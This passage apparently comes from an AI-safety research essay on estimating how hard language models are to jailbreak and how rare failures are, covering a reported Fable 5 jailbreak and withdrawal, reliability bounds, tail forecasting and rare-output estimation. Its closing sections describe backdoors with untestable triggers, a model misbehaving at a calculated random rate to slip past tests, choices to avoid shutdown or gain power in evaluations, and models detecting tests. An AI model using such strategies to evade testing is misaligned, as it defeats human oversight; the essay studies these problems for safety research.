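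An "attempt" in the first row is a whole search that may involve many queries, so the rows are not directly comparable. The last column avoids this problem by comparing the two models under the same attack. Fable 5 was 1.7 or 7.1 times as hard to break as Opus 4.8, depending on the attack.

Even the 1.7 figure may overstate the gain. Fable 5 returned an empty response far more often than Opus 4.8, and an empty response can't be harmful. Among the requests that each model did answer, the adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. The empty responses still count as real protection, because they stop the attack. But the similar success rates suggest that Fable 5 was only slightly harder to mislead when it did answer.

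The measured effort also depends on how many judges must agree that an answer is harmful. Across the two kinds of attack that Franco used on every model, an attacker needed about 37 attempts per harmful answer from Fable 5. For the same attacks and answers, the figure would be 22 if one judge's vote were enough and 122 if all five had to agree.

Franco later tested a newer model, Fable 5.1, and found it easier to break than its predecessor. A single persuasive rewording produced 597 harmful answers, compared with 33 from Fable 5. Franco had also switched to a newer attacking model, so the increase could come from the change in target, the change in attacker, or both. Franco argues that a stronger attacker is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since Fable 5.1 did better in at least one category, and treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size. Running the new attacker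 on Fable 5 would separate the two effects, but Franco had not done this.

### The Fable 5 restrictions

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the government's concern. A US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone.

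The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. The government restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

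Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, and said at the launch that probably no model could be made fully robust. After testing the model before release, it expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and a few narrow but harmful ones. At the end of June, it still knew of no universal jailbreak for the model. The Amazon discovery fits this forecast if one accepts Anthropic's view that it was minor.

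But the forecast was about kinds of jailbreak and didn't estimate when outsiders would find one or how much effort they would need. *Redeploying Fable 5* doesn't say how many hours red-teamers spent before the release, or how long Amazon's researchers took, so nobody can check an effort estimate against the event. Testing that concentrated on universal jailbreaks could also have been entirely accurate without warning of the narrow finding that led to the model's withdrawal from the market.

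A public release greatly increases the number of people looking for failures, so the discovery of one within days wouldn't by itself prove that an effort estimate was wrong. Suppose that red-teamers spend 3,000 hours on a model without finding a failure, which puts the mean effort per failure found above about 1,000 hours. If 10,000 people each spend an hour on the model on the day it is released, they could still find up to ten failures that day. To predict when the first failure will appear, a company needs to estimate the public's total effort as well as the effort per failure.

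Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor. Its strongest evidence is that other models could do the same work, a claim that outsiders with access to Amazon's report could check. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong. The government's first response suggests that officials either disagreed about the severity or didn't yet know enough to judge it. The episode also affected other companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says that the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly because of similar concerns.

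The new classifier's figure of more than 99% has the same limitation as OpenAI's 0.05%. Anthropic trained the classifier to block that technique, so an attacker who uses it will now need far more attempts, but one who uses a different technique may need no more than before.

### Rating a jailbreak by more than effort

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic suggests scoring each jailbreak on four questions:

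- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Developers can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

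Attacker effort, as used here, belongs mostly to the last question, which Anthropic calls discoverability. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero, and one that is already public gets the full score. A secret technique also scores zero if a trusted person reported it and keeps it confidential, even if it was quick to find. The score therefore reflects how available a technique currently is, and it can jump overnight if somebody publishes the technique, even though the effort the first attacker spent hasn't changed.

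The first question can override the others. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, it gets the lowest level and the scoring stops. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably get that level, no matter how little effort it took to find. This seems right for judging immediate harm, but an estimate of the model's robustness should still count such a finding, because attackers may find it worthwhile to develop an easy way past the safeguards into something more harmful.

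The scale also rates the same behaviour differently over time. Anthropic's example is a user tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but today any scanner can, so it scores zero. A company could therefore report fewer severe jailbreaks from one year to the next without making its model harder to break.

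### A fair test of whether the gain carries over

No experiment so far has measured how much more effort unfamiliar attackers need to defeat a model after adversarial training than an otherwise similar model without it. Ziegler and colleagues compared otherwise similar classifiers before and after adversarial training, but tested them with the same group of contractors who had supplied the attacks for training. OpenAI tested Astra with unfamiliar attackers, but compared it with a different model. Wallace and colleagues came closest in a smaller experiment, training copies of the same defender against different attackers. The copy that faced an attacker trained through self-play became the most robust on attacks held back from training. However, most of those attacks came from OpenAI's own automated attackers, and the researchers measured whether attacks succeeded, not how much effort they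 took.

A better test would compare two copies of one model that differ only in whether they had adversarial training. Both should refuse about the same share of harmless requests. Researchers would randomly assign attackers to the copies without telling them which copy had the training. Some would be attackers whose successful attacks were used in the training. Others would be people with different methods, and automated attackers newly trained against each finished copy. All attackers would use the same definition of a failure, and the researchers would record how many queries and hours each attacker used.

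If effort rises about as much for a wide range of new attackers as for the familiar ones, *p* has probably fallen. If it rises only for the familiar ones, the gain is mostly in *A*. A result in between, like the 18-fold and threefold changes for Astra, would at least show how much a developer should discount its own figures.

The human part of such a test can be short when failures are easy to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in effort, the researchers would need about 50 finds against the untrained copy and 25 against the trained one. Redwood's contractors took 20 minutes per find without the tool, which implies roughly 16 hours of attacks on each copy. For a system where each find takes 27 hours, the same calculation gives about 1,300 hours per copy. The researchers would need more time than these estimates suggest because finds by the same person tend to resemble each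 other, so they would want many attackers as well as many hours.

Training a fresh automated attacker would cost much more. GPT-Red used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a production model, and a fair comparison would need a new attacker for each copy. The developer would also have to wait until the measurement is complete before training the model on what these attackers find, and then recruit or train new attackers for the next round.

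## Whether observed failures predict much rarer ones

Even if adversarial training made a model harder for every attacker to break, those attackers would find only failures that turn up within hours or days, while a catastrophic failure might occur once in a billion inputs. The earlier illustration, which put that rate at about 8,700 hours per find, assumed that common and rare failures follow the same law. Engineers had already faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plants, and most of their findings are discouraging. Newer methods for language models do better over a limited range, but they use information that a measure of attacker effort doesn't include.

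### A ceiling on the failure rate

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, showed that testing puts a ceiling on a program's expected failure rate, even if nobody knows how often each fault causes a failure. Suppose a program has *N* faults, and one of them causes failures at a constant rate of λ per hour. Testers run the program for *t* hours and fix every fault the first time it shows itself. This fault stays hidden for the whole test with probability e^(−λ*t*). If it stays hidden, it goes on causing failures at rate λ, and if it doesn't, it is gone. Its expected failure rate after the test is therefore

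λ·e^(−λ*t*)

Testers will almost certainly catch a fault with a high λ, and a fault with a very low λ does little harm if it survives. The worst case lies in between. The derivative of the expression with respect to λ is

e^(−λ*t*)·(1 − λ*t*)

which is zero when λ = 1/*t*. At that rate the expected contribution is 1/(e·*t*), with e ≈ 2.718, and no other value of λ gives more. Adding up the *N* faults gives a ceiling of

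*N*/(e·*t*)

For 100 faults and 4,720 hours, the estimated length of Anthropic's first bounty, the ceiling on the expected rate is 100/(2.718 × 4,720), or about 0.008 failures per hour (one every 128 hours). The actual rate can be higher, but if all 100 faults had the worst possible λ, about 37 would survive on average, and the actual rate would exceed 0.01 per hour less than 2% of the time.

The formula doesn't depend on how many failures the testers saw, so a developer can calculate the ceiling before testing starts, but this also discards information. Anthropic's bounty produced no universal jailbreak, which by the *H*/3 rule puts the rate below about 0.0006 per hour, a twelfth of the formula's ceiling. Both limits are far too high for catastrophic failures. To lower the ceiling for 100 faults to one failure in a billion hours, testers would need about 37 billion hours, or more than four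 million years.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) list the formula's assumptions in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*. Each fault has a constant failure rate, no two faults fail on the same inputs, fixing one does not affect the others, and testers notice every failure and fix its fault immediately. They can relax the last assumption. If a fault causes *d* failures before it is properly fixed, the ceiling becomes *N*·*d*/(e·*t*), so five failures per fix would raise the ceiling in the example to about 0.04 per hour.

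The assumption that a fix does not affect other faults is harder to defend for adversarial training, which adjusts parameters that the model also uses for everything else. Software engineers can estimate how many faults a program contains, but it is unclear what *N* would mean for a neural network. When new attacks on the Go programs exploited an old weakness in slightly different ways, a researcher could have counted one fault or hundreds.

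### When testing doesn't match use

The rate λ is specific to a particular mix of inputs. Participants in Anthropic's bounty were trying to jailbreak the model, so 0.008 per hour is an upper bound only for further hours of the same kind of attack, not for ordinary use.

The search advantage gives a way to convert one into the other. Suppose an hour of attack triggers fault *i* *Aᵢ* times as often as an hour of ordinary use does. If the fault's rate in ordinary use is *u*, it survives *t* hours of attack with probability e^(−*Aᵢut*), and the same calculation as before limits its expected rate in use to 1/(*Aᵢ*·e·*t*). The ceiling for all the faults together is

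(1/(e·*t*)) · Σ 1/*Aᵢ*

Even if attackers have a high average advantage, the ceiling can rise if they are much less likely than ordinary users to trigger a single fault. If the attackers have an advantage of 1,000 on every one of the 100 faults, the ceiling falls from 0.008 per hour to 0.000008. But if they have that advantage on only 99 faults and are 1,000 times less likely than ordinary users to trigger the last one, the ceiling for that fault alone is 0.08 per hour, ten times the original ceiling for all 100.

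*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) makes a similar correction for ordinary software, based on how often each block of code runs in testing and in use. In one example, a program has three blocks of equal length, and the first always runs, followed by one of the other two. If testers send 99% of runs down one branch and users split evenly between the two, the ceiling rises 17-fold, because users run the neglected branch 50 times as often as testers did. If testers split their runs evenly, the ceiling stays the same however users split theirs. Bishop calls this "fair" testing and doubts it is possible for programs in general. A language model has no obvious equivalent of separate blocks of code, so it is hard to see how anyone would calculate the correction for one.

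The problem also occurs in practice. In Bishop's plot for a commercial teleswitch, reliability dropped suddenly after about five weeks of use. The cause may have been the move from field trials to full service.

### Why very low rates stay out of reach

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is the classic account of the problem. It considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or an average of one failure every ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

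They then asked whether extrapolation could shorten the wait. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed the first six bugs. On a curve fitted to these figures, each further fix cuts the rate by a factor of about four. Butler and Finelli assumed, for the sake of argument, that the curve holds down to the required failure rate. The program would then meet the requirement once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs they examined, the time needed to find the last bug that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

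This result applies to the 8,700-hour illustration. Even someone who knew the right law for certain would still have to find and fix the rare failures to benefit from it. Knowing the law would only save them the work of confirming the final result.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that receives few inputs but is quick to test. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for the same requirement is about 1.3 years. An AI system that makes one high-stakes decision a day may not qualify, even though its developer can run many copies, because somebody has to supply realistic decisions and work out whether each answer was right. Butler and Finelli say this often takes much longer than running the program, and Ziegler and colleagues ran into the problem after only 100,033 snippets.

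Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing has diminishing returns. In tests of a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 units after 130, while total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364. Testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but reliability grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults with the highest rates first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

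They don't think a better statistical model would help, because the observed failures contain too little information. A bad fix can also make a program worse by any amount, and apparently the only way to rule that out is to run the program for a long time after the fix.

Bishop and Bloomfield quote a rule that Littlewood and Strigini derived for a system that has run without failing. If all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, then after *T*₀ hours without a failure the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

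*T*₀/(*T*₀ + *t*)

After a program has run for 4,720 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 4,720 without failing and a 9% chance of running another 47,200. The odds are much better if there is good reason to think the program may contain no faults at all. If the probability that it has none is 90%, its chance of surviving never falls below 90%, however long it runs. The evidence for that probability has to come mostly from somewhere other than testing, such as the program's design.

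Measured attack times support the same conclusion. Littlewood and colleagues asked in 1993 whether attackers succeed at a constant rate. In *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to propose that an attack has three phases. Attackers first learn about the system and rarely break in. They then try standard methods and succeed much more often. Once those run out, they have to invent new methods, and successes should become rare again.

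During the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as expected if breaches occur at a constant rate. It is therefore reasonable to calculate a mean time between breaches while attackers still have known methods to try. The fit doesn't justify using that mean once attackers need new ideas, as they presumably do to find a failure that has survived many rounds of adversarial training.

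### Forecasting from near misses

These calculations all treat a test as a pass or a fail, but with a language model, testers can also measure how close a query came to failing. A query with a one in 10,000 chance of producing the unwanted behaviour (its elicitation probability) will almost always pass a single test, but somebody who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the behaviour at least once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast behaviour over far more queries than they test.

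The first step is to measure the elicitation probability *p* of every query in a test set. Let *Q*(*n*) be the value of *p* that only one query in *n* exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a fair estimate of *Q*(100) and a rough one of *Q*(1,000). It can't measure *Q*(100,000) directly, so that value has to be forecast.

The highest values of *p* can differ by many powers of ten. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each one into a score,

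ψ = −log(−log *p*)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p*. It is −2.63 for one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one in two.

The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one known as the Gumbel distribution. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, this implies that for high scores

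log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

which is a straight line with a negative slope *a*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in *n* exceeds the score at which *S* is 1/*n*, so the forecast score is

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

and reversing the two logarithms gives the forecast probability, *Q*(*n*) = e^(−e^(−ψ(*n*))).

Suppose, for illustration, that the fitted line puts *Q*(100) at 10⁻⁶ and *Q*(1,000) at 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third each time *n* grows tenfold, here from 6 to 4. *Q*(10,000) is then about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and *Q*(100,000) is about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. A developer whose worst query in a test of 1,000 failed one time in 10,000 should expect 100,000 queries to include one that fails about one time in 60.

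### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries per topic. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific forbidden answer, because a single pass through the model is enough to calculate it. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

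The method's forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline that fits a curve to all the scores, not just the highest, was off by 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. The method's forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, which matters because a low forecast makes failures seem rarer than they are.

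A method that is usually within a factor of ten but off by a factor of 50 on average must sometimes miss very badly. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or about 3,000-fold. Many of these misses probably involved forecasts and true probabilities that were both close to zero, since the average gap between the two was under two percentage points.

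The method did better at forecasting how common dangerous queries would be, meaning queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. Its average error on these forecasts was about sixfold (0.8 orders of magnitude), while the baseline was off by a factor of several thousand.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned behaviour, which is closer to a failure that nobody is trying to cause. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as a role as a business or medical assistant, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how many sets of instructions would lead it to choose the bad option were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the baseline. This is encouraging, but they caution that a model's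 answers to such questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

The forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion in actual use would extend to a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect this to need only "slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". The extra distance on the plot is small, but nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far out.

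A different kind of failure also need not lie on the same line. Suppose the model in the made-up example also fails every time on one query in a million, because of some rare trigger. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of including no such query, in which case the ten highest scores and the forecast based on them would not change. The method would still predict a worst elicitation probability of about 6.5% for a million queries, but there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them made the model fail every time.

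The most important assumption is that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, so their forecast describes the same automated attacker sending more queries of the same kind. They acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model, and users may use it in new ways. A small public trial could make the test queries more realistic, but it wouldn't cover better attacks that people think of later.

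One of their experiments comes close to forecasting attacker effort. They used early results to predict which of two attacking models would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget. The predictions were right in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the true difference was more than a hundredfold, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

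### Measuring the risk of a single query

The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring a small probability by repetition takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring it this way. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They collected 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request and compared them with the single answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word.

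| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A patient person with no skill could therefore get a harmful answer to most of these requests from three of the models. An effort count that allows only one answer per query would make the same models look far stronger.

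The last column depends heavily on the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's false alarms are rarer than that, at least for this model's answers. Still, some of the flagged answers may be harmless, and Angell and colleagues list the judge as a possible source of error.

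Their cheaper method is importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it refuses less often, collect answers from the copy, and correct for the alteration. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the copy does. With *h*(*x*) equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers is

(1/*k*) · Σ *h*(*x*)·*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

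Suppose the original gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the copy one time in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the original would contain an average of 0.05 harmful ones, and so nearly always none. A sample of 500 from the copy would contain about 50, each weighted as about a thousandth of an answer.

Angell and colleagues found that this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 answers. However, the copy has to fail in much the same ways as the original. If the copy rarely shows a kind of failure that the original has, the estimate will usually be too low. The researchers reduce this risk by blending the copy with the original and choosing the blend that gives the steadiest estimates.

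Their 10,000 direct samples can confirm probabilities only down to roughly one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of about five in a trillion, and these rest on the method alone. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but most outside testers don't. So far they have tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

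### The effect of rewording

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. The probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several powers of ten. For one request, the estimated probability for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. In a sample of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original wordings and to 61% of the most dangerous rewordings.

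Two people asking for the same thing in different words can face risks that differ by a factor of 100,000, so we can't extrapolate reliably from any single wording. An attacker may also spend hours on one wording when a trivial change would have worked, so a long search doesn't necessarily mean the failure was hard to reach.

Estimates for many wordings make prediction possible again. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict how likely the rest were to include a query above a given level of risk. The predictions were reliable, but the test was easy because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both parts. Predicting the risk of new requests would be harder and more useful.

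### Estimates that don't need an example

Importance sampling only works if it produces some failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a 2024 paper from the Alignment Research Center, Wu and Hilton looked for methods that don't need any.

They illustrate the idea with a model that scrambles its input using a secure hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so the effort an attacker needs is practically infinite. Yet anyone who knows how the function works can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the outputs as random. In this example, an attacker's failure to find such an input is almost no evidence about the failure rate.

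Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a language model would pick a particular next token. They used three very small models and fed them eight kinds of random text. The true probabilities, which they measured by brute force with about 4.3 billion inputs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random testing was unlikely to produce the token even once.

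Two of the methods used importance sampling, with an automatic search for inputs that produced the token. Another split the model's internal signal for each sample into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. The 65,536 samples gave about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, enough to register an event with a one-in-a-billion probability even if none of the real inputs had produced it.

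Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat random testing. The result is disappointing for the internal approach, but Wu and Hilton still prefer it as a research direction because it doesn't depend on a successful search. It might also lead to a new kind of training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, since the estimate comes from inputs on which the model fails. Training it to lower an internal estimate could also reduce failures that no search has found.

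Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this comparison had overstated how well importance sampling works. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no suitable input, so the estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton had replaced such zeros by fitting a correction to the known answers, but a developer estimating the risk of a real catastrophe would not have those answers.

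Parulekar and Liu propose another internal method, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, if nine stages each have a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, the chance of reaching the last is one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates count equally, their method beat the older internal one on two of the three small models and roughly tied on the third. The older method tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent, so it can do better when underestimates are penalized more heavily, as seems right for catastrophic failures.

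These experiments were much simpler than a real safety test. The target was one token, the input was random text, and the largest model had four layers. Wu and Hilton note that the behaviour people worry about involves long answers or actions in the world. They suggest that a tester might eventually catch a deceptive model by estimating the chance of catastrophe over a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real situation some small probability, but nobody can yet do this for a large model.

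### What an effort count would need

According to Wu and Hilton, any method of red-teaming can become an importance-sampling estimate if the tester can calculate the weights. The same formula then applies to inputs, where *p*(*x*) is the chance that input *x* turns up in actual use and *q*(*x*) is the chance that the attacker tries it. Each failure is weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the average over all attempts estimates the failure rate. An effort count includes the failures and the number of attempts but not the weights, so a failure that users would meet daily counts the same as one they would never meet.

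The weights can't be calculated for human red-teamers, because nobody can say how likely a person was to think of a particular input. An automated attacker is more promising because a language model assigns a probability to everything it writes, which gives *q*(*x*) for a single attempt. A second model trained on real traffic could supply a rough *p*(*x*). The calculation would be harder if the attacker revised its drafts after each reply, and the estimate would still omit inputs that the attacker never tries.

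| Method | What it gives | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker effort | Hours or queries per failure for one group of attackers | A record of all attempts, including unsuccessful ones |
| Worst-case bound | A ceiling on the expected failure rate | The number of faults, and testing that matches use |
| Tail fit of Jones and colleagues | The likely worst query among many more | Later queries of the same kind, and one law for the whole tail |
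| Importance sampling of Angell and colleagues | The chance of a harmful answer to one query | The model's internals and a reliable judge |
| Internal estimates of Wu and Hilton | The chance of a rare output, without an example of it | So far, a tiny model and simple inputs |

Of these measures, only the effort count accounts for an inventive attacker, because it is recorded while one is at work. The others come closer to measuring a failure rate because researchers decide in advance which inputs matter.

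An experiment could show how well attacker effort predicts rare failures. It would need a small model and a kind of failure that a program can recognise, so that researchers could measure the true failure rate by brute force. They would put the model through many rounds of adversarial training. After each round, they would publish two forecasts of the failure rate, one from attacker effort and one from a tail fit, and then measure the rate. If the model failed on one input in a million, testing 100 million inputs would produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

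Human attackers could cover only part of that range. If they needed 20 minutes to find each failure at a failure rate of one in a thousand, and effort rose in proportion to rarity, they would need 333 hours to find each one at a rate of one in a million, and more than 8,000 hours to find 25. Automated attackers would have to do most of the searching.

The researchers should also plant a few failures that work differently from the rest, with triggers whose frequency they know, and hide them from the forecasters. Otherwise, the forecasts might be accurate only because all the failures in the experiment were of one kind.

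## Whether tests can stand in for real opportunities to do harm

A planted failure is a fault that the model isn't trying to hide. Some catastrophes would be different because the model would choose to cause them, and only when it expected to succeed. A red-teamer can stage an opportunity to take over a data centre, but nobody would give a model a real one as a test. How much the staged version reveals depends on whether the model would act the same way given a real opportunity.

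If tests can't stand in for real opportunities to do harm, attacker effort could rise without the risk falling, as Shlegeris warned. Training might only teach the model to recognise staged situations, or the model might do harm only under a condition that no tester can produce.

### A trigger that nobody can produce

The standard example comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Evan Hubinger discusses it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to codebreakers. Nobody had found its two prime factors when Hubinger wrote, though he thought somebody probably would one day. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains those primes. The model can check them with one multiplication, but a red-teamer has to find them to trigger the misbehaviour. Knowing the rule doesn't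 help the red-teamer do that, as with the Bitcoin blockchain example in Redwood's announcement.

The example matters because many conditions are easier to recognise than to produce, though nobody expects a model to pick this particular number. Hubinger also mentions the date, which is a weaker case because a tester can try to fake it. Other conditions may be impossible to meet, and a red-teamer who suspected such a trigger couldn't even show that the model had a failure.

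Cryptographers have proved a similar result for models with backdoors. A dishonest trainer can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor that responds only to inputs signed with a secret key. Anyone with the key can make the model fail at will, but nobody without it can feasibly find such an input by querying the model.

Hubinger also considers a model that can't tell tests from real use and misbehaves at random, hoping that the first time falls after its release. Suppose the developer checks *m* actions before release and the model takes *n* afterwards. One bad action among the first *m* gets the model retrained, and one among the next *n* is a catastrophe. If the model behaves well with probability *c* each time, its chance of passing the tests and then causing a catastrophe is

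*c*ᵐ(1 − *c*ⁿ)

which is greatest when *c*ⁿ = *m*/(*m* + *n*). If there are as many tests as uses, the model succeeds at most 25% of the time. If there are nine times as many tests, that falls to about 4%, but with only a thousandth as many tests as uses it is 99%.

When tests far outnumber uses, a model that misbehaves at random does best at a rate of about one in *m*, where *m* is the number of tests. Bishop and Bloomfield found the same failure rate to be the worst for an ordinary software fault. A model could aim for this rate, whereas an ordinary fault would have it only by bad luck. Even so, random misbehaviour is the easier case for a developer, because every extra test reduces the model's chance of passing the tests and then misbehaving in use. Hubinger points out that this holds only if the model cannot find any difference between tests and use, which is hard to arrange when the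 model is looking for one.

### Describing a trigger instead of producing it

Christiano proposes making the attacker's job easier by letting it describe an input that would make the model misbehave, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without having to produce one. An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is to turn up in use, and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. If there were a 30% chance that somebody published the factors while the model was in use, and the model would almost certainly misbehave if it received them, the overseer would put the risk at about 30%. Training would then penalise the model for that risk, even though nobody had seen it misbehave.

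The second estimate is harder because nobody can write the input, so the overseer can't run the model on it and has to work out the answer from the model's internals. Hubinger's overseer is a strengthened copy of the model itself, which should contain information about any condition that the model's behavior depends on. But a copy of a badly motivated model may be badly motivated too, so Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that people still had reason to trust, and retraining the model from just before the problem appeared.

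This is a plausible research programme, but it depends on reading a large model's internals much more reliably than anyone now can. It would also change what attacker effort measures, because attackers would spend their hours finding a description that convinces the overseer, whether or not anyone could carry out the attack.

### The case that refraining is easy

Redwood's team took a more hopeful view of these catastrophes after the injury experiment. Their classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a passage. But the catastrophes that worried them most, such as a model taking over a data centre without its operators noticing, would require the model to do many difficult things well, and it could avoid them by not trying. The team thought a model with the right incentives should find it easy not to try, and called this one of their core reasons for optimism.

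If they are right, much of the difficulty with rare failures disappears. Suppose a takeover needs 20 particular steps, and a harmless model takes each of them by chance one time in ten. It would complete all 20 about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so developers would not have to extrapolate the rate of accidental takeovers. They would only need to know whether the model is disposed to attempt one. A model that has learned to refrain in thousands of varied staged situations might well follow the same simple rule in real ones, whereas the injury classifier had to handle endless ways of describing harm.

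The team suggested testing this by training the story-writing model itself instead of a filter, and by counting only vividly described injuries as failures. A model too weak to write such descriptions would almost never fail, and a model able to write them should also understand enough to learn to avoid them.

The right incentives are hard to specify because training can reward a model only for what it does in training. A model that never seizes power and one that refrains only when it might be in a test behave identically during training, so they earn the same reward. Training may still favour the first rule because it is simpler, and training tends to favour simple rules. But this advantage shrinks if the model already keeps track of whether it is in a test, because following the second rule then takes little extra work.

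Models do seem to represent internally whether a prompt is a test or actual use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six openly available models with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal signals. In all six, the probe could tell test prompts from prompts typical of actual use, with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen prompt typical of actual use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

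### How realistic the staging has to be

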